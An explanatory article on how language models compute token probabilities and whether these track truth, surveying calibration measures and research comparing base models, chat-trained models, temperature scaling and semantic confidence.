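# Do language models' token probabilities track truth, and can they be read as beliefs or communicative intent?

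## What a token probability is and what it might tell us

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text by assigning a probability to every token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) that could come next in a passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write by repeating this prediction, adding one token each time. Each token in an answer therefore has a probability, and people use these probabilities to flag answers that may be wrong, to work out what the model believes, and to judge what it means to say. Whether the probabilities can serve all three purposes depends on how the model computes them and what its developers trained it to do.

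### From text to probabilities

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in" to explain how a model computes token probabilities. The model first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and then passes the embeddings through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each embedding separately. The model predicts the next token using only the last token's embedding in the final layer. Any information linking New Orleans to Louisiana must therefore reach that embedding before the model can give "Louisiana" a high probability.

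From this final embedding the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that stretches or shrinks the gaps between scores. Take the prompt "The capital of Australia is", with invented scores and a vocabulary of only three tokens:

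| Token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | at T = 0.5 | at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 0.705 | 0.879 | 0.547 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.260 | 0.119 | 0.331 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.122 |

The ranking stays the same at every temperature, but the probability of "Canberra" ranges from 0.547 to 0.879 with no change in the model. A token probability therefore means little without the temperature used to compute it. Developers can also add a number between −100 and 100 to any token's score before the model picks a token, according to OpenAI's API reference page, *Create chat completion*. Adding 2 to the score of "Sydney" would raise its probability to 0.721 and make it the most likely token.

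The simplest way to choose a token is to draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so at T = 1 this model would write "Sydney" in about 26 runs out of 100. At a temperature of 0, it picks the most probable token every time, or nearly every time. Other methods remove the unlikely tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps tokens in order of probability until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. Google's *Generate content with the Gemini API* gives an example in which three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a top-p of 0.5 keeps only the first two.

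### The probability of a whole answer

Most answers run to more than one token. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with all the earlier ones in place. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write it as

p(y | x) = Π p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and y the answer. If "Canberra" has probability 0.705 and a full stop after it has 0.8, the string "Canberra." has 0.564. Software usually works with logarithms, because a sum of logarithms is easier to handle than a product of many small numbers. Hence the name "logprobs" for the figures that companies return to users.

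Multiplying token probabilities penalises longer answers. If every token in a ten-token answer has probability 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.35. Researchers often correct for this by taking the T-th root of the product, where T now stands for the number of tokens, which gives 0.9 in this example. This makes long and short answers comparable, but the result is an average over tokens and no longer the probability of any output.

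A model may also split an answer's probability across different wordings, such as "Canberra", "It is Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", so each string can have a low probability even when their total is close to 1. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, therefore define the probability of an answer as the sum over all strings that express it. For the prompt "Paris is the capital of", the sum covers every continuation that means France. Nobody can list all those strings, so practical methods only approximate the sum.

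When a model writes out a chain of thought before answering, the reasoning has usually settled the answer by the time the model states it. Suppose 7 chains in 10 arrive at Canberra and 3 at Sydney, and the model gives each chain's conclusion a probability of 0.99. Someone who looks at a single run sees 0.99, which is the probability of the answer given that run's reasoning. Across all the runs, the probability of Canberra given the question alone is about 0.7.

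### What each stage of training rewards

Developers usually train a model in stages, and the probabilities take on a different meaning with each one.

The first stage, pretraining, is next-token prediction. The developer feeds the model the beginning of an existing passage and adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. With the probabilities above, the penalty is 0.35 if the passage continues with "Canberra" and 1.35 if it continues with "Sydney". Suppose 70 in 100 such passages name Canberra and 30 name Sydney. The average penalty is then lowest when the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.7 and Sydney 0.3. Pretraining therefore trains the base model to match the frequency of words in text, and text is a skewed record of the world.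 Wagner and Abend cite a finding by Paik and colleagues that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention the colour of a yellow one.

The next stage, instruction tuning, uses the same loss on instructions paired with helpful responses. The model still learns to match a distribution of text, but the text is now good answers. People who write these answers look up the capital of Australia, so the target distribution mostly no longer includes the 30 passages that named Sydney.

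In the last stage of training, developers reward whole answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces several answers to one prompt, people rate them, and training makes the better-rated answers more probable. Developers usually train a second model to predict the ratings and use its predictions in place of most human ratings. They also use rewards that a program can compute, such as whether code passes its tests.

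If training rewards "Canberra" with 1 and every other answer with 0, the expected reward equals the probability of "Canberra", so the best value for that probability is 1, whatever the training text looked like. In practice, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier distribution. With the standard form of that penalty, weighted by β, the best new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). Starting from 0.705, the probability of "Canberra" rises to 0.867 if β is 1 and to 0.946 if β is 0.5. That difference comes from the developer's choice of β, not from any evidence about Australia's capital.

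Wagner and Abend conclude that a model can be used to continue a text as people would, to give the best single answer, or to report how likely an event is, and that each of these three tasks has its own ideal probabilities. They argue that researchers often take a probability suited to one task and interpret it as if it belonged to another.

### Measuring whether confidence matches accuracy

Researchers who treat token probabilities as confidence check them against right and wrong answers to measure calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If it is perfect, 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, even if the confidence values are too high or too low overall.

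Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of answers in its bin. An ECE of 0 is perfect. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better.

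Three imaginary models show how these measures can disagree. Each answers 100 questions and gets 70 right.

| Model | Confidence and results | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.7 on all 100 (70 right) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Two-level | 0.9 on 60 (54 right); 0.4 on 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Inflated | 0.99 on 60 (54 right); 0.89 on 40 (16 right) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.79 |

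The flat model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which 30 answers to distrust. The inflated model is badly overconfident, but it ranks its answers as well as the two-level model does. A user with some past results could correct the overconfidence by reading 0.99 as 0.9 and 0.89 as 0.4. Relabelling can't help distinguish the flat model's answers, because they all have the same confidence.

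Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC the less useful measure for deployed systems because it ignores whether the probabilities match how often the answers are correct. That is true for someone who must decide whether to rely on a single answer, knowing how bad an error would be, but the ranking matters more to someone who has time to check only 40 answers out of 100. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also warn that ECE changes with the choice of bins, and that a model can push it towards zero by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence, as the flat model does.

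The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If an answer is right with probability q and the forecaster reports p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², where lower is better, and it is lowest at p = q. With q at 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, and reporting 1.0 gives 0.30. Economists use the same rule to encourage people to report their opinions honestly. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a payment of $1 − (1 − x)² if a claim turns out true and $1 − x² if it turns out false, where x is the announced probability. Someone who is 70% sure expects 79 cents from announcing 0.7 and only 70 cents from announcing 1.0. The cross-entropy loss used in pretraining is also a proper scoring rule, applied to the next token, but a reward for the best answer is not.

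Developers seldom publish these figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Three readings of one number

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a pupil who is bad at geography, and then asks for the capital of Australia. The model answers "Sydney", with a token probability of 0.95.

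A probability of 0.95 is far too high as an estimate of the chance that the answer is right. Anyone can check this by collecting many such answers and counting the correct ones, which will be few. This failure doesn't show how the model does on ordinary questions, where its probabilities might match the share of answers that are correct.

The number is no better as a measure of how strongly the model believes something, though for a different reason. If asked directly for Australia's capital, the same model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.97. The request for a role-play changed what the model was likely to write, but presumably didn't remove any information about Australia. Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for beliefs inside the model, in a representation that marks claims as true or false and that the model uses in deciding what to output. A model with such a representation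 could mark "Sydney" as false and still write it with a probability of 0.95. We can't tell whether a model does this by counting its correct answers.

Communicative intent is what a speaker means to get across to an audience. The 0.95 seems easier to read as a sign of intent than of belief, but the probability alone can't distinguish a model that has such an intent from one that doesn't. If the model means anything by "Sydney", it means to portray a pupil's mistake, and 0.95 could reflect how well the word fits that role. But a base model continuing a badly researched travel blog might write "Sydney" with the same probability, and no one would suppose that it was playing a role for an audience.

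Even where the readings seem to agree, a probability doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish uncertainty due to the question, such as an ambiguous request, from uncertainty due to gaps in the model's knowledge. A probability of 0.5 can come from either, and standard calibration measures treat them alike, even though more data would reduce only the second kind.

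### Who can see the numbers

At the end of 2026, outsiders can get token probabilities from only some commercial models. OpenAI's interface can return them for each output token and for up to 20 alternatives at each position. However, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the request for probabilities whenever the model reasons before answering. Token probabilities are therefore unavailable for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which always reason, but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning.

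Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that lets developers call Claude with OpenAI's software. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores requests for token probabilities and always returns an empty field for them.

*Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, the Google blog post that introduced token probabilities on the Vertex AI platform, advertised them as a view into the model's reasoning. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the user J_Kvt later asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none. The reply was that the 3.X models intentionally no longer provide them, though Google's reference page still lists the fields. In July 2026, Google also deprecated the temperature, top-p and top-k settings (Google, 2026).

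The Chinese company DeepSeek is the most open of the four. Its interface returns up to 20 alternatives per position and, according to DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*, has a separate field for the tokens of the model's reasoning. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can compute the probability of every token in the vocabulary. If a closed model returns no probabilities, researchers have to sample many answers and count how often each appears, or ask the model to state its confidence.

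## Multiple-choice tests before and after chat training

Multiple-choice tests make it easier to read a token probability as confidence. Only one option counts as right, and each answer is a single token, such as A, B, C or D, so researchers don't have to multiply probabilities along a sentence or add them up over different wordings. They show the model a question with its options, read off the probability of each letter as the next token, and compare these probabilities with the share of right answers. Base models have often been well calibrated on these tests, while chat models usually give their answers far too much probability.

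### Base models on lettered questions

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four of Anthropic's base models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Each prompt listed the options with letters in brackets and ended with "Answer:". The questions came from BIG Bench, a large collection of language-model tests; MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects; and several harder sets. The largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Calibration almost always improved with model size, and it improved further when the prompt included a few solved examples.

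These results depended on the format. Without a list of options, a model may split its probability over different wordings of the same answer. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply and calibration worsened. The largest model chose the new option too rarely, even after 20 solved examples. An ordinary multiple-choice question only requires a model to compare the listed options, but "none of the above" requires it to judge whether any of them is right.

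### From choosing an answer to judging one

Kadavath and colleagues therefore asked models about one answer at a time. The prompt gave a question and a proposed answer, followed by the options (A) True and (B) False. They called the probability the model assigned to "True" P(True). On a mix of correct answers and randomly chosen wrong ones, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

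P(True) also works for questions without options, because the model can write an answer first and judge it afterwards, but this proved harder. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) for the model's own answers was poorly calibrated and usually stayed near 0.5. Adding examples mainly improved calibration rather than AUROC. Listing five of the model's answers to the same question before asking about one of them also helped, especially when the answers were short. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were then right much more often than the model's answers in general. Part of the difficulty is that a model's mistakes tend to be answers to which it already assigns a high probability. Models of every size sorted answers into right and wrong more accurately when the answers came from smaller models.

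Another measure, P(IK), is the probability that "I know" the answer, and it needs no proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions, added an output to the model, and trained the model to predict the share that were right. If 20 of the 30 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They then tested the largest model on other kinds of question, and repeated the experiment with four kinds of question in the training data. The table gives the AUROC for each.

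| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and Python |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

After training on trivia alone, the model still separated the arithmetic problems it could solve from the others very well, so much of its ability to rank questions carried over to a new subject. Its probabilities were less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.194 on arithmetic, against 0.042 after training that included arithmetic. P(IK) also measures success, which doesn't always require knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three times in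 four, so its P(IK) should be about 0.75.

### What chat training changes

In a quick additional experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its probabilities were badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on three tests. For two options, that temperature changes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.86 and 0.14. Since one number was enough, the results suggest that the training had mainly widened the gaps between the scores. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that a temperature could not correct.

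A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU before and after post-training. OpenAI described the base model as "highly calibrated" and found that post-training hurt its calibration significantly, though the text gives no figure for the calibration error. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams, so the model is unlikely to have become less calibrated because it lost knowledge. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense single out this report as an exception among developers.

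Post-training changes both the model's parameters and the format of its prompts. Developers wrap a chat model's input in a chat template, markers that divide the conversation into user and assistant turns. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effects of these changes in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* by testing six chat models on MMLU with and without the template, alongside their base versions. The table shows the ECE, computed over all four options of each question.

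| Model | Base | Chat model, no template | Chat model with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training accounts for most of the increase, about 0.13 on average, and the template adds less than 0.03. In each family, the larger chat model is better calibrated than the smaller one, but still worse than its base version.

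Letter probabilities are also harder to interpret in chat models, which may begin a reply with "Sure" or the first step of an explanation. This lowers the probability of every letter. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) separates uncertainty about the format from uncertainty about the answer. If a model starts with a letter 60% of the time, and picks B in 70% of those cases, the raw probability of B is only 0.42. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, correct for this by dividing the probability of each valid answer by the total for all valid answers. The correction raised Gemma 3 4B's average AUROC across seven tests from 0.538 to 0.748, but hardly changed GLM-4 9B's. Gemma was still miscalibrated after the correction, with an average ECE of 0.256.

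### Which stage of training does the damage

Researchers disagree about whether instruction tuning or reward-based training causes the overconfidence. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, attribute it to instruction tuning. They trained the base model LLaMA-7B on instructions paired with responses and measured its ECE after each of three passes through the data. Calibration got worse with more passes in almost every version of the experiment. Alpaca, a dataset that an OpenAI model generated from 175 examples, worsened calibration more than OpenAssistant, which thousands of volunteers wrote. Zhu and colleagues attribute this difference to Alpaca's many similar entries. Calibration worsened much less when they used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

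Zhu and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to the model trained on Alpaca, and its ECE hardly changed. This is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning does not harm calibration, because the model was already poorly calibrated and they used LoRA for this stage, which had also limited the harm from instruction tuning.

Xie and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They started from the chat model Qwen3-4B, whose original training had ended with reinforcement learning, and trained it further on the same data in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, which uses the cross-entropy loss, as pretraining does; GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning; and DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. The table gives averages over seven tests, some of which used a yes-or-no version of P(True) instead of the probability of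 an option.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues attribute the result to the different training objectives, because optimizing a reward, unlike minimizing cross-entropy, keeps adding probability to any answer with even a slight advantage. The experiment shows that supervised fine-tuning can repair a chat model's calibration where reward training on the same data does not. However, neither GRPO nor DPO raised the ECE above its starting point, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the original miscalibration.

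To see how chat training affects calibration, it is better to compare successive versions of one model, as Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) did in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They found that a version of Mistral 7B trained with DPO after supervised fine-tuning was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated.

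The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the supervised training differed so much. Xie and colleagues trained on the same kinds of question that they later tested, including questions about whether the model's own answers were right, so the loss rewarded accurate probabilities for exactly the tokens they measured. Zhu and colleagues made repeated passes over a small set of general instructions, which did little to train the model to match its confidence in an answer letter to its accuracy. Cross-entropy training favours calibration on the training data, but a model can lose calibration on other data.

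### Overconfident but still informative

Like the imaginary inflated model, a real chat model might be badly overconfident and still rank its answers well. To find out, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, gave 14 chat models questions from five multiple-choice sets, nearly 600,000 prompts in all. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and ECE was −0.21, which is not statistically significant). AUROC, on the other hand, rose with accuracy, with a correlation of 0.83. These are five of the models:

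| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

Accuracy is only part of the explanation. SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's probabilities distinguished its correct answers from its mistakes much better. The type of question also mattered. The average AUROC was only 0.579 on WinoGrande, a set of deliberately tricky questions about what a word in a sentence refers to.

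Plaut and colleagues then let the models abstain when their top probability fell below a threshold chosen using just 20 questions with known answers. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and an abstention scored zero. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score per 100 questions rose from 1.7 to 27.0, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. Falcon 7B's rose from −112.9 to −2.7, but that gain isn't evidence of skill, since a model that never answers scores zero.

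Calibration does not also improve with scale across the 14 models of Plaut and colleagues, although an earlier comparison had raised hopes that it would. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4's answers were right 93% of the time when it gave them a probability of about 0.96, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5. That comparison covered only two models and one kind of exam.

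Poor calibration causes practical problems even when the AUROC is good. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents whenever the model's confidence in an answer falls below a threshold. The original Qwen3-4B gave most answers a confidence near 0 or near 1, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased it from under 2% to over 83%. An operator could then use the threshold to control how often the system looked up documents, and a threshold of 0.7 achieved 95% of the possible gain in accuracy with lookups for 58% of the questions.

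### Confidence in the model's own answers

When Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), they pointed out that a language model usually has no explicit way to tell its own words from someone else's. A chat template provides one by marking each turn as the user's or the assistant's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used these markers to test whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They placed the same answer to an MMLU question in either the user's turn or the assistant's, then asked the model whether it was correct.

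On average over six models, P(True) was 0.158 higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, and the expected calibration error was 0.098 higher. The gaps were larger when the models stated their confidence as a percentage or in words, although the percentage prompts also used the phrase "your answer" rather than "the answer". GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with P(True) 0.076 higher for answers in its own turn.

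Since only one of the four options can be right, a model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315% for answers in the assistant's turn, depending on the method, and between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's turn. The models were overconfident about both, but much more so about answers that looked like their own.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. They suggest that a model implicitly trusts whatever it has generated, since it would otherwise have generated something else. But in the main experiment they inserted all four options in turn, so many of the "own" answers were answers the model would not have chosen. The markers alone were enough to raise confidence. Another possible cause is post-training. The assistant's turns there mostly contain good answers, so a model could learn to treat the assistant's marker as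 a sign of quality. The results count against the idea that these models mainly defer to users, because deference would have raised confidence in the users' answers.

A developer can reduce the model's overconfidence without retraining it. After the model answers, the developer starts a new prompt, presents the answer as the user's, and asks how likely it is to be right. This adds a step and doesn't change the probabilities with which the model chose its answer.

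### What a single temperature can repair

Kadavath and colleagues' temperature of 2.5 is an example of temperature scaling, the standard way to correct overconfidence after training. A developer takes a set of questions with known answers, finds the temperature that gives the right answers the lowest average cross-entropy loss, and divides the option scores on all later questions by that temperature. This doesn't change the ranking of the options, so accuracy stays the same.

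Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, applied this to two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Qwen2.5 and the Arabic-adapted Jais. They answered 2,816 medical exam questions in English and 4,927 in Arabic. The probability Qwen gave its answer was above 0.99 for 68.9% of the English questions, but only 65.6% of those answers were right. In Arabic, it was above 0.99 for 54.6% of the questions, and 52.0% of those answers were right. Mariya fitted the temperature on half of the questions and measured the ECE on the other half, using 20 different splits.

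| Model and language | Accuracy | ECE before | Temperature | ECE after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56.1% | 0.388 | 8.7 | 0.068 | 0.734 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43.0% | 0.487 | 10.9 | 0.035 | 0.646 |
| Jais, English | 36.9% | 0.244 | 3.4 | 0.042 | 0.600 |
| Jais, Arabic | 30.8% | 0.308 | 5.7 | 0.042 | 0.579 |

Temperature scaling removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error. It could not improve the AUROC, which Mariya computed from the gap between the two highest scores, because dividing every gap by the same number leaves the order of the gaps unchanged.

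Jais's low calibration error after scaling is almost useless, because nearly all of its Arabic answers had a confidence of about 0.3, close to both its accuracy and the level of random guessing. It is well calibrated in much the same way as the imaginary flat model. Qwen's probabilities on the English questions were more useful. Keeping only the 20% of answers with the highest confidence reduced the error rate from 43.9% to 9.8%.

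A temperature also cannot remove a preference for a particular letter. Jais chose option C for about 60% of the Arabic questions, although the right answers were spread evenly over A to D. The preference depended partly on how Mariya read the answers. Jais often replied with an Arabic letter, so Mariya added the probability of each Arabic letter to that of its Latin counterpart. Counting only the Latin letters changed the predicted answer for 35% of the questions and reduced the share of C to about 29%, but barely changed accuracy or AUROC.

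A temperature also works only for the kind of question a developer used to choose it. Both models needed a higher temperature for the Arabic set than for the English set, so the English temperature would have left them overconfident on the Arabic set. Mariya doesn't attribute the difference to the language, because the two sets also differ in subject and level.

### Models that developers train to be calibrated

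In 2026, developers began to offer models explicitly trained to be calibrated. A typed decision model takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without generating any text. A program could use one to decide which department should handle a customer's message. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Li, 2026) audited two of these models: Jev, which the company TypeSafe offers only through an online interface, and Laya, whose parameters are public. Laya is trained with proper scoring rules, which in theory reward it most for reporting accurate probabilities.

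Both models ranked their answers well, with AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.96. Evidence on their calibration is mixed. Brom and Li cite Deußer and colleagues, who found Jev well calibrated on 37 datasets, and Sharma and colleagues, who found it systematically underconfident on a synthetic benchmark. Users can also misread the "confidence" that Jev returns, which is its top probability rescaled so that random guessing counts as 0. With four options, a probability of 0.7 becomes a confidence of 0.6.

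The audit mainly tested a guarantee that a business might want to give, that the model will be right 95% of the time when it decides alone. The obvious method is to take a sample of questions with known answers and find a threshold above which 95% of the model's answers are right. With this method, the guarantee failed in 147 of 190 evaluations, even though the sample and the later questions came from the same population. Searching through many possible thresholds favours those that did well on the sample by luck. A stricter procedure, Learn then Test, accepts a threshold only if the sample provides strong statistical evidence for it, and with this procedure the guarantee held in all 190 evaluations. For example, 20 right answers out of 20 are not enough to establish an accuracy of at least 95% with the usual 5% risk of error; that takes 59 out of 59.

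Learn then Test does not guarantee accuracy when the questions change. With a threshold chosen on English requests to guarantee 95% accuracy, Jev reached that level in only 8 of 51 other language versions of the same dataset. Ordinary typing errors were enough to invalidate a guarantee based on clean text, and a single typo could change even a decision with a probability of 0.9999.

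## Open-ended answers: confidence in a meaning

Users rarely list the options when they ask a chatbot a question, so a model can split the probability of one answer across many wordings. If asked for the capital of France, it might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris".

### Counting meanings

The usual remedy is to ask the same question many times, group the answers by meaning and count them. Suppose a small model answers 50 times at a temperature of 1, with these invented results:

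| Meaning | Wordings | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | "Paris" (16), "It's Paris" (11), "The capital of France is Paris" (8) | 35 | 0.70 |
| Rome | "Rome" (6), "It's Rome" (3) | 9 | 0.18 |
| Berlin | "Berlin" (6) | 6 | 0.12 |

The most common string makes up only 32% of the answers, but the most common meaning makes up 70%. That second share is the model's semantic confidence. With 50 samples, it has a standard error of about 0.065, and like a token probability, it depends on the temperature.

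Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed grouping answers by meaning in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues popularized the idea a year later with semantic entropy, a measure for detecting hallucinations (plausible falsehoods). Semantic entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is the share of each meaning. It is 0 if all the answers agree and rises as they spread over more meanings. In the example it is 0.81, while the same formula applied to the six strings gives 1.67, so about half of the apparent uncertainty concerns the wording. Semantic entropy can rank answers by how doubtful they are, but it isn't a probability, so researchers can't compare it directly with the share of right answers the way they can with semantic confidence.

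### How next-token training could calibrate meanings

Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the exact next token, so there is no obvious reason for its semantic confidence to match its accuracy. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran and colleagues found that the two often match in base models and proposed an explanation.

They group answers with a collapsing function, B, which takes a question and an answer and puts the answer in one of K classes. For factual questions, they used the chat model Qwen3-14B to reduce sentences to short answers and to decide which short answers mean the same, so that "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" count as one. For mathematics problems, they compared the final results. A model is B-confidence-calibrated if its confidence in the largest class matches how often that class is right. The definition allows any grouping, and a model may be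 calibrated for one grouping but not another.

The explanation starts from what a miscalibrated model loses. Take the questions on which a model has a semantic confidence of 0.7, and suppose its most common answer is right on only 60% of them. Now multiply the probability of every string in the top class by the same factor, e^τ, and rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. If c is the confidence and a the accuracy, the average cross-entropy loss on these questions changes from L(0) to

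L(τ) = L(0) − aτ + log(1 − c + c·e^τ)

The slope of this curve at τ = 0 is c − a, here 0.1, so a slightly negative τ reduces the loss. The best value is about −0.44, which lowers the confidence to 0.6 and reduces the loss by about 0.023 per question. If the confidence equals the accuracy, the slope at τ = 0 is zero, and no value of τ can reduce the loss because the curve is convex.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove this in general. They call a model locally loss-optimal for a family of adjustments if no adjustment in the family would lower its loss. For any B, a model is perfectly B-confidence-calibrated if and only if it is locally loss-optimal for adjustments like the one above, which raise or lower the top class's probability by an amount that depends only on the confidence. They also prove that a model is nearly calibrated if and only if it is nearly loss-optimal.

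This theorem alone doesn't show that any real model is calibrated. We must also assume that during pretraining the model learns every simple adjustment that would lower its loss. This is plausible because developers of language models track the loss on text outside the training set and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often train past that point because they care more about the error rate, and some of those classifiers are severely overconfident.

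It is less obvious which adjustments are easy for a language model, because it can directly change only the probability of the next token, not that of a finished sentence. To name Paris less often, it must lower the probability of starting with "The" by an amount that depends on what share of sentences starting with "The" name Paris. If g is the chance that an answer ends up in the top class once it contains a given token, the model must multiply that token's probability by 1 − g + g·e^τ and then rescale. With τ at −0.44, the factor is 0.64 for "Paris", 1 for "Rome", and 0.75 for "The" if 70% of the sentences that start that way name Paris.

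Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could make these changes if it had the values of g. The adjustments should therefore be easy for a model that can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. It needn't know which answer is right. The whole argument has three steps, and only one of them has a full proof:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| If a model can predict the distribution of its own answers, the adjustments are easy for it to learn. | Conjecture, with a proof that a small circuit could carry them out |
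| A base model has already made every adjustment that is easy to learn and lowers the loss. | Assumption, with a proof of a weaker result about neural networks |
| If no adjustment of this kind lowers the loss, the model is calibrated, and the reverse. | Proof |

### Testing the explanation

The explanation predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It does not predict calibration for models trained on rewards, which minimise a different loss, or for models that work out the answer in a chain of thought.

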